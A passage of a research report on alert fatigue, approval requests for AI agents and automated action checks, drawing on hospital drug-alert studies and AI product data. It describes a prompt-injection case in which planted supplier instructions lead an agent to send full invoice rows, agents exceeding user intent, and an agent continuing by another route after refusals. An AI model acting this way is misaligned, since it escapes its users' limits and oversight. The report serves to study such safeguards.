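
The data therefore supported overload more than desensitisation, but six reminders are too few to test desensitisation well. The clinicians had already seen thousands of similar reminders, so they may have been desensitised to the format before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

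If an extra reminder causes a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, adding one can reduce the number of reminders a clinician accepts. A clinician who sees three per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. With a fourth, the rate would fall to 14%, and the clinician would accept 4 × 0.14 = 0.56. However, the study mainly compared different clinicians and did not add reminders to anyone's screen, so it can't establish that a fourth reminder would have this effect.

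### Why the same warning becomes less informative

How informative a warning is depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker adds a warning to 80% of an agent's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Warnings on wrong answers | Warnings on right answers | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
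| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In general, if *p* is the share of wrong answers, *s* the share of wrong answers that get a warning, and *f* the share of right answers that get one, then

share of warnings that are true = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The agent improves across the three rows while the checker stays the same. As wrong answers become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings. A user who investigates every warning finds about one error in every three when 5% of answers are wrong, but one in 13 when 1% are. To keep 30% of warnings correct when 1% of answers are wrong, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about 2% of right answers instead of 10%.

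A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes is the extreme case. It appears on every answer, so *s* and *f* are both 1 and the formula reduces to *p*. The notice reminds the user that errors exist but does not help the user find them.

People may respond to false alarms by heeding warnings about as often as the warnings are true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Ancker and colleagues suggest it as one reason for low response rates. If users did exactly this, they would catch 24% of errors when 5% of answers are wrong (80% × 30%), but only 6% when 1% are wrong. The better agent would still be safer, because users would accept about 9 wrong answers per 1,000 instead of 38, but the warning would contribute much less to that safety.

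Real drug alerts can have a base rate this low. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the interaction was not relevant to the patient or the doctor was already dealing with it.

The same arithmetic applies to software that checks agents' reports. In Yang and colleagues' test, 91% of FaithDetector's flags were correct, but that share would fall if agents made fewer false claims and the checker's false-alarm rate stayed the same.

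### Rare errors without a warning

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if false alarms haven't made them less attentive. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added test mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where few patients have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% when they saw the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

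Some of these misses happen because people answer too quickly. In a 2007 experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Later work by Wolfe's group found that this helped less when the targets were harder to see.

Reading an agent's answer is different from scanning a picture, so the percentages won't carry over. But the direction of the effect matters for the experiments on traces and explanations. In most of them, at least half of the answers were wrong, so participants had good reason to look hard. People who use an agent that is wrong once in a hundred answers will probably catch a smaller share of its errors with the same display.

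### Ranking alerts by severity

Hospitals have tried to save doctors' attention for the alerts that matter most. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors accepted 29% at the hospital that showed alerts differently according to severity and 10% at the hospital that showed them all in the same way.

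For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%. The first hospital's software blocked those orders, so the 100% doesn't show that its doctors paid more attention. Doctors at both hospitals could override moderately severe alerts, so the rates for those, 29% and about 10%, are a fairer comparison. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about the comparison, suggests that doctors at the first hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

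In 2015, a Boston hospital replaced its own outpatient records system with a commercial one. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts after Conversion* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before and after the change.

| Severity | Old system | New system | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Blocked the order | Pop-up, reason optional | 100% | 8.4% |
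| Middle | Pop-up, reason required | Pop-up, reason optional | 29.3% | 7.5% |
| Lowest | A line of text, no response needed | Pop-up, reason optional | – | – |

Interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and many of the new ones were less important. But doctors also accepted a smaller share of alerts for the same drug pairs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%. The new system also showed alerts later, when the doctor had filled in the whole order and was about to sign it. It showed them all together, and the doctor could dismiss them all with one click.

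Wright and colleagues counted an alert as accepted only if the doctor cancelled the new drug or stopped the old one. A doctor who kept both and ordered extra blood tests counted as overriding the alert, so the low acceptance rates make the doctors' response look worse than it was. The study counted this way for both systems, so the method can't explain the fall in acceptance.

Putting an alert's severity in its text may not be enough. Van der Sijs did this at a Dutch hospital and summed up the result in the chapter's title as "better informed but increased overriding". The systems with better results also changed what the doctor had to do at each severity level.

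### Switching alerts off

In March 2016 the Boston hospital stopped showing the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked for them. This halved the number of interaction alerts that interrupted doctors. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of the middle group rose from 6.9% to 9.2%.

Acceptance in the middle group had fallen by about 22 percentage points in the change of system and recovered by about 2. It should have recovered much more if the number of alerts had been the main problem. Wright and colleagues think the timing and design of the alerts mattered more. They also suggest that doctors may already have stopped trusting the alerts, in which case removing the bad ones later would not quickly restore that trust. The hospital still had almost three times as many interrupting alerts as under the old system, so the experiment doesn't show what returning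 to the old number would have done.

Another hospital got a similarly modest result after it retired irrelevant alerts. Pharmacists' override rate there fell from 93% to 86%, according to Ancker and colleagues.

Choosing which alerts to remove is hard. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off 24 alerts that doctors often overrode, and concluded that there were few opportunities to do so for everyone. A surgeon may learn something from an alert that is useless to a heart specialist.

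Masud and colleagues propose using the patient's history instead. In 52% of the Alabama hospital's allergy alerts, the patient had received the same drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug. They have not yet tested whether this is safe, and a patient who received the drug before may have reacted to it.

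### Alerts that block the order

An alert that blocks the order can't be dismissed with a click. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of such an alert for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. Clinicians in one group saw a pop-up stating that the software could not process the order. They could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the other group got a warning call from a pharmacist, which was already normal practice.

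Clinicians responded as desired, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 blocking alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group. The effect was strongest in the first three months, then steadily declined, though a difference remained at the end. This is some evidence that clinicians became desensitised even to an alert they couldn't simply click away.

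The ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the blocking group got needed treatment late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The researchers found no infection or blood clot caused by the delays, but the blocking alerts had involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the other group.

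The alert had a large effect on what clinicians ordered. But the trial didn't measure how many cases of bleeding the alert prevented, so nobody can tell whether it did more good than harm.

### Correct warnings that did not help patients

Even a true warning that people act on may not improve the outcome. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a pop-up that warned of a sudden loss of kidney function, which is dangerous and often missed by staff because it has no symptoms. The trial included 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. For half of them, the pop-up appeared whenever someone able to order treatment opened the patient's record. For the other half, the software recorded when the pop-up would have appeared but showed nothing.

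Staff responded to the alert. Within a day, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the group without alerts. They also added the kidney injury to the problem list for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without. But within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had got worse, needed dialysis or died.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. The four teaching hospitals showed no such increase. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients in total, so chance may explain part of the difference. The changes in care that the researchers measured did not appear to explain it.

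The alert told staff about a condition with no proven treatment, and it did not name an action that would help this patient. The same group later tested alerts that named drugs which might be harming the kidneys. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* reports that patients received less of these drugs, but again there was no significant overall effect on worsening, dialysis or death. Patients taking one class of stomach drugs did benefit. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. They found that the injury got worse less often with alerts, but they found no reduction in deaths.

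### Doctors and users of agents

A doctor who sees an alert about warfarin knows what the drug does, knows the patient, and can often judge the alert in seconds. The alert follows a fixed rule and usually describes a real interaction, even if it is unimportant for this patient. A parent who reads that an AI agent's answer about an aquarium "may contain errors" has none of these advantages.

This difference may also change which mistakes people make. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts, though both groups still overrode about 99% of them. The team suggests that less training in pharmacology may be one reason for the difference. If people with less knowledge defer more to warnings, users of agents may have the opposite problem to doctors and reject too many right answers. In the example where 1% of answers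 are wrong, someone who rejected every answer with a warning would avoid 8 wrong answers but lose 99 right ones. Hospital override rates are therefore a poor guide to how users of agents will respond to warnings, although the arithmetic of false alarms applies to both.

The evidence on repeated warnings is easier to apply. Once the parent has told the agent that the family lives in Tacoma, a warning about residency on each later answer adds nothing and distracts from useful warnings. The agent should bring up residency again only if something changes, such as a cousin from Oregon joining the trip.

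Companies could also copy the silent alerts from the kidney trial. They could withhold a warning from a random half of the answers that trigger it, record where it would have appeared, and compare how many right and wrong answers users accept with and without the warning. If the warning is about a serious risk, they would need a limit on harm that would end the test, as the hospital trials had.

Severity is harder to rank for an agent's answers than for drugs. Experts can agree in advance that certain drugs must never be combined, but the harm from a wrong ticket price depends on what the teacher does with it. Software that only returns an answer may not have that information. If the agent is about to buy the tickets itself, the software can take into account the price, the number of tickets and whether the sale is final.

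## Requests to approve an action

If the agent is about to buy the teacher's 56 tickets, many products will stop it at the payment page and ask the teacher for permission. The software holds back the tool call, describes the action to the user, and waits for an answer. The user can usually allow the action once, allow all similar actions from now on, or refuse. If the user refuses, the software tells the agent, which may then look for another way to do the job.

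### What a request asks of the user

To answer well, the teacher has to understand the action, foresee its effect, and judge whether it serves the purpose of the trip. Suppose the request reads "Allow the agent to submit this payment?" The teacher knows what a payment is but can't tell from this whether the sale is final. The teacher also can't judge whether the purchase suits the trip, because the request doesn't show that the agent mistakenly chose the resident price several steps earlier.

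*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval request in which every part looks fine. A user asks an agent to go through supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it would break the user's rule.

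Choosing "always allow" is harder still, because the user has to foresee actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent search a sales folder for a price list and permanently allows the search tool. The agent can later search the user's whole home folder without asking again.

### Browser warnings and phone permissions

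People often approved such requests without much thought long before AI agents existed. In 2010 Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 users of a privacy tool. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permission screen when they installed an Android app.

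But design can make a large difference. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings of insecure connections, but only a third of Firefox's. The two browsers have different users, which may explain part of the gap.

### Anthropic's data on Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

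Anthropic also ran an experiment through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions. That model blocked 937 of them (89%). Readers can calculate from the published totals how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

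| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the software missed, so using them as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Automated checking becomes the default

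Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a preview in March. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Large organisations still had to switch it on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change that. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans.

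Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check for actions riskier than reading files or editing files within the project. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

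Other products handled permissions differently. Michael and Roesner tried five agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had an automated check that users had to switch on. In ordinary chats, ChatGPT asked about every action that needed permission, and users couldn't approve any in advance. Michael and Roesner also found that Claude sometimes acted without asking, such as when it created an email draft, even under the setting "Needs approval". The only stricter setting blocked the tool altogether.

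### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, and the 97% is the weakest of them. Let *b* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *d* the share of those that the user does refuse, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% could therefore be catching every dangerous action or none.

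The experiment is better evidence because it measures *d* directly. But the testers were paid to finish a task in a disposable environment, so they had little reason to refuse a command. Developers would probably catch more in their own projects. Even if they caught three times as many, that would be 41%, less than half of what the automated check caught.

The fall from 17% to 5% could be due to alert fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous request appeared. If not, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

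The 89% may also overstate how well the software works, because clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognise than the mistakes agents make in ordinary work. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, with a rough 95% interval of 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

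Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Hossain and colleagues tested a different automated check, without human reviewers, on tasks in which planted instructions tried to mislead the agent. The check cut the number of runs with a forbidden action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These results add to Anthropic's evidence for automated checking, but nobody has yet compared automated checking with careful reviewers who have something of their own at stake.

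### Why people reject more plans than actions

Anthropic contrasts the 39% of plans that users reject with the 3% of actions they refuse, as a sign that people think harder about plans. Part of the gap may be a matter of counting. A plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If users objected to each step 3% of the time, independently of the others, they would reject a plan of *n* steps with probability

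1 − 0.97ⁿ,

which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. The same scrutiny per step could therefore produce both figures.

Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes. A developer who wants the tests written first will reject the plan even if nothing in it is dangerous. Refusing a single command is more likely than rejecting a plan to delay work already under way.

Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe the work in ordinary language and users can compare them with what they wanted. A command may be unreadable to anyone but a specialist. Plans probably come up for approval far less often than single actions, so users have less chance to form a habit of approving them.

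Correcting an error early also saves more time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people from a university supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited pictures and played a cooking game. They checked its work either only at the end or also at intermediate points, which a program chose to minimise the expected time for checking and repairs. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the intermediate checks and 265 without them, and 39 of the 48 people preferred having them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven runs contained an error, so the savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

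None of this shows that people review plans well. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, and most participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans.

### Requests to people outside software

The best evidence on non-developers comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Every approval request described the action in plain words.

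The first group decided whether to approve each of the 18 actions. For the second group, an AI model approved eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
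|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 18 | 60% |
| AI model decides on some actions | 10 | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who decided on every action refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 requests to read and didn't need to understand program code. More than a third of the requests were for something the user hadn't asked for. Not all of these unrequested actions were harmful, though, and 88% of this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight.

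The rules gave the weakest protection because people seldom used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already been careful, but the study can't establish the reason. Yan recruited some of the group that set rules later, without random assignment, but found a similar result when excluding them. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

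In the second group, users approved 46% of the unrequested actions, even though the AI model had picked out every one. So when an automated check refers a doubtful action to the user, its effectiveness depends on the information in the approval request.

Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions.

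| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in a short statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, according to the statement, the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The reader still had to compare this with the instruction to send totals only. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The statement may have helped further, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from about 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved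 7 of 30 forbidden actions with or without the statement.

Users take 17 seconds longer to answer the fuller request than the short description. If one request in 100 were forbidden, they would have to answer about 325 of the fuller requests to stop one more forbidden action. That would take an extra hour and a half, and they would also refuse about 19 more harmless actions. Detailed requests are therefore practical only if software handles most actions without asking the user.

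### Which actions still need a request

An automated check can recognise that deleting a thousand files is dangerous, but it may miss a problem with buying 56 resident tickets because the purchase looks like what the teacher asked for. A request for approval, like a question about an assumption, is most useful when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse and only the user has the missing information. Payments, messages to other people, publication and permanent deletion often qualify. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

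Uncertainty is another reason to ask the user. Hossain and colleagues' check returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, and they suggest passing those cases to the user with a note of what is missing. Blocking them automatically would stop some harmless work.

For actions the user can easily reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. The agent can then continue without waiting for an answer. Nobody in the study used such a design, so its effect on mistakes is unknown.

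### What the request should say

The teacher could judge a request like this: "Buy 56 non-refundable tickets for 6 adults and 50 children, all at the price for Washington residents, and charge $1,754 to the school's card." It shows what will change, whom the action affects, and whether the teacher can undo it. It also shows the mistaken assumption to the one person who can correct it. A line below the request could repeat the teacher's original instruction.

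The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared about whether they could reverse an action. In the survey, 69% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes. The study recommends telling users in the request whether and how they can undo the action. No experiment has yet tested that information separately from the rest of a request.

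The answers a request offers also matter. Li and colleagues built a system that replaces a general "always allow" with narrower standing permissions. When an agent wants to email a financial report, for example, the user can choose which files it may attach and who may receive them. Sixteen people tried the system, and 15 preferred it to ordinary requests. They granted the narrower permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose "always allow" in the ordinary design. The teacher could allow purchases from the aquarium up to a fixed amount, for that day only.

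### After a block or a completed action

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way. The agent may ask the user, but the software itself does so only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A user who looks only at the finished work may therefore not learn that the agent first tried something else.

One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit he had tried to set. The study suggests letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, a teacher who stops an agent from uploading a list of pupils' names to one website probably doesn't want it to upload the list to another.

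A report of a blocked action should therefore cover what the agent tried to do, why it was stopped, and what it did instead: "The software blocked an upload of the class list to a public website. The agent saved the list on your computer. The aquarium has not received it." Such reports needn't be frequent, since Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions include a block at one company that uses auto mode.

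Users also need these reports because many blocks will be mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and 83% of the real actions that went too far. If one action in 1,000 goes too far, about five blocks in six would stop something harmless. The agent can usually find another way to do the task, but the user may prefer the original one.

After a completed action, the report should give the result and any remaining chance to reverse the action, such as a cancellation deadline. The report should come from the log and note any difference from what the user approved. If the price changes between approval and payment, the software should ask again, as Hossain and colleagues' design does when an action's details change. A report is even more necessary when the software approved the action by itself, because the user never saw a request. The software can group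 routine changes in one line and list payments, messages and deletions separately.

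## What recipients of an agent's work are told

When an agent buys tickets for a school trip, it reports the purchase to the teacher. The parents who pay for the trip see only the letter the teacher sends home. They are recipients of the agent's work, but they have no access to the trace of what it did. In a hospital, the recipient is often a patient, whose health may depend on work that someone else checked.

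### From the record to the patient

Suppose a patient asks through her hospital's website whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. As in the earlier example of an AI summary, an agent relies on a March note that lists a blood thinner and doesn't open the June note in which a doctor stopped the drug. It drafts a reply telling her to avoid ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding. Her clinician reads the draft, adds a friendly line about the knee and sends it.

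Hospitals have a good reason to want AI-drafted replies to patients, which may reduce burnout among clinicians. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes patients' messages as a cause of burnout and cites a health system where clinicians reported less burnout after it introduced AI drafts.

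The table shows who can see what if the clinician copies the draft into a separate messaging program.

| | Agent's log | Clinician | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| March note | Listed as opened | One click away, if the draft links to it | Not shown |
| June note | Absent from the list | In the record, for anyone who looks | Not shown, but she remembers the visit |
| Agent's draft | Stored | Shown | Not shown |
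| Clinician's changes | Absent | Known | Not shown |
| Final message | Absent | Shown | Shown |

The patient is the person most likely to notice the mistake, because she knows she no longer takes the blood thinner. But she can't see where the statement came from, so she may think her doctor has reviewed her treatment and wants her to start taking it again.

### How copying breaks the record

Inside the drafting software, a provenance record can link the sentence about bleeding to the March note. The software usually stores that link separately from the text, so when the clinician copies the draft, the clipboard carries only the words and perhaps their formatting. The messaging program then creates a new item with the clinician as its author. In PROV terms, the message lacks a *was derived from* link to the draft. Neither program can add one, because the drafting software has no record of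 where the text went and the messaging program has no record of where it came from.

Software can't reliably find the draft again afterwards. A hash of the draft no longer matches once the clinician adds a single word, and a search for shared wording gives only a probable match. Even if links to notes survive the copying, a clinician may rewrite a sentence from memory, and the linked note may not support the new version. The patient may also not have permission to open the note.

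The loss can cause further mistakes when the hospital files the message in the patient's record. Suppose another agent summarises the record a year later. It finds a message signed by a clinician and cites it as evidence that the patient takes a blood thinner. The citation passes the usual checks because the message does imply that the patient takes one. A doctor who opens both the note and the message sees that they agree, although the message only repeats the note.

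A hospital can avoid some of this by drafting and sending messages in one system that keeps the draft, edits and links together. A simpler protection is to name the source in the sentence, as in "Your record from March lists a blood thinner, so please avoid ibuprofen." The source then stays in the text when someone copies it, and the patient can reply if the record is out of date.

### What an AI label does to patients' opinions

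Most discussion of what to tell patients concerns a simpler disclosure, a label saying that AI helped write the message. Cavalier and colleagues tested such labels in late 2023 with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Participants read imaginary exchanges about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others, which doctors checked for accuracy. The researchers randomly labelled each reply as coming from AI or from a human, or left it unlabelled, so some labels were false.

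| | Ratings | Satisfied with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 1,657 | 85.0% |
| Written by doctors | 1,642 | 75.6% |
| Labelled as AI | 1,099 | 78.0% |
| Labelled as human | 1,092 | 82.0% |
| No label | 1,108 | 81.0% |

Participants rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label (95% interval 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 points compared with no label (0.01 to 0.17). Unlabelled replies scored about the same as those with a human label, perhaps because people assume that a person wrote a message unless they learn otherwise.

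The label's effect did not measurably depend on who had written the reply or how serious the topic was, so it can be subtracted from the AI replies' advantage. An AI reply with an honest label would score about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply with an honest label.

The exchanges were imaginary, and the respondents were older and better educated than the committee members who did not respond. Patients may also have become more used to AI since 2023. The study measured satisfaction, usefulness and feeling cared for, but not trust.

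Other experiments have found that labels lower trust. In 2024 Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed people identical medical advice with different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they believed AI had been involved, even alongside a doctor. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for their work. Trust fell further when someone else revealed this than when the person admitted it, which is a practical reason for disclosure.

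### Whether a label helps anyone judge the message

Cavalier and colleagues suggest that their results show no automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. The experiment can't establish this because the replies contained no planted errors for participants to accept or reject. A patient who likes a message less because of its label may still believe everything in it.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi came closer to testing this in 2024 with almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, using news headlines instead of medical messages. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate whether it was true or false, so the label didn't help them tell which headlines to doubt.

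A calculation shows why a bare label can do little more. Let *m* be the share of messages that AI drafts, *e*₁ the share of those that contain an error, and *e*₂ the share of the other messages that do. Before seeing a label, a patient should put the chance of an error at

*m* *e*₁ + (1 − *m*) *e*₂.

After seeing an AI label, the patient should put the chance that the message contains an error at *e*₁, the error rate for AI drafts. If AI drafts half of the messages and makes errors in 4% of them, while clinicians make errors in 2% of theirs, the label raises the chance from 3% to 4%. About one in 25 labelled messages is then wrong, and the patient still can't tell which. If AI and clinicians make errors at the same rate, the label should not change the patient's estimate.

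The wording can make the label even less informative. In a follow-up survey by Cavalier and colleagues, 893 people ranked five versions. The shortest came first most often, with 33% of the top rankings: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The researchers' health system is adopting it. But it would fit both a message that the doctor wrote and ran through a spelling checker and one that an AI wrote and the doctor barely changed, in which case "written by Dr. T." is misleading.

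### The penalty and the right to know

The objection to labels is that they penalise good work. Participants in the Duke study rated the same words lower when they believed AI had written them, which is unfair to a clinician who has carefully checked a good draft. Labels may also harm patients if they lead them to ignore sound advice. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby adds that a bare notice will mean little to patients, while technical details may overwhelm people who trust their clinicians to decide well.

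Cavalier and colleagues reply that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, regardless of how this affects their satisfaction. Clinicians already know far more than patients, and hiding the use of AI would widen that gap. Others they cite base the duty to disclose on respect for patients' autonomy, which does not depend on whether patients like what they learn. Cavalier and colleagues also consider letting each patient choose whether to receive such notices, but think this would be hard to manage.

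The penalty they found is too small to justify hiding the use of AI, since 78% of ratings were still positive with an AI label. The stronger objection to the label is that a patient who learns only that "automated tools" helped can object to AI in general but has no particular statement to question. If the message also names the March note and gives her someone to contact, she can correct the record. Nobody has compared these two kinds of notice in an experiment that included messages with errors.

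### American rules for clinicians

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some software that supports medical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision without replacing their judgment, and let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets this test.

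The FDA recommends that the software or its documentation describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it performed. Besides this general information, the FDA wants the output to include relevant facts about the patient and to point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one example, software lists treatments for kidney failure, explains how the patient's data match the criteria in medical guidelines, and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record.

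This part of the guidance covers the data used in a particular run, though not every tool call. Software that followed it would show the clinician that the advice on ibuprofen is based on a blood thinner recorded in the March note. It would reveal the problem with the June note only if it had detected that it had not read everything. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader, which is consistent with the evidence from hospital alerts.

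The guidance is not binding, and the test does not impose a general duty to disclose. A developer can satisfy the law in another way or accept that its software will be regulated as a device. The legal test also depends on what the software is *intended* to make possible, not on how often clinicians catch its errors. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but it does not set a rate at which clinicians must catch errors. It recognises that people rely too much on automation, especially under time pressure, so software for urgent decisions does not pass the test.

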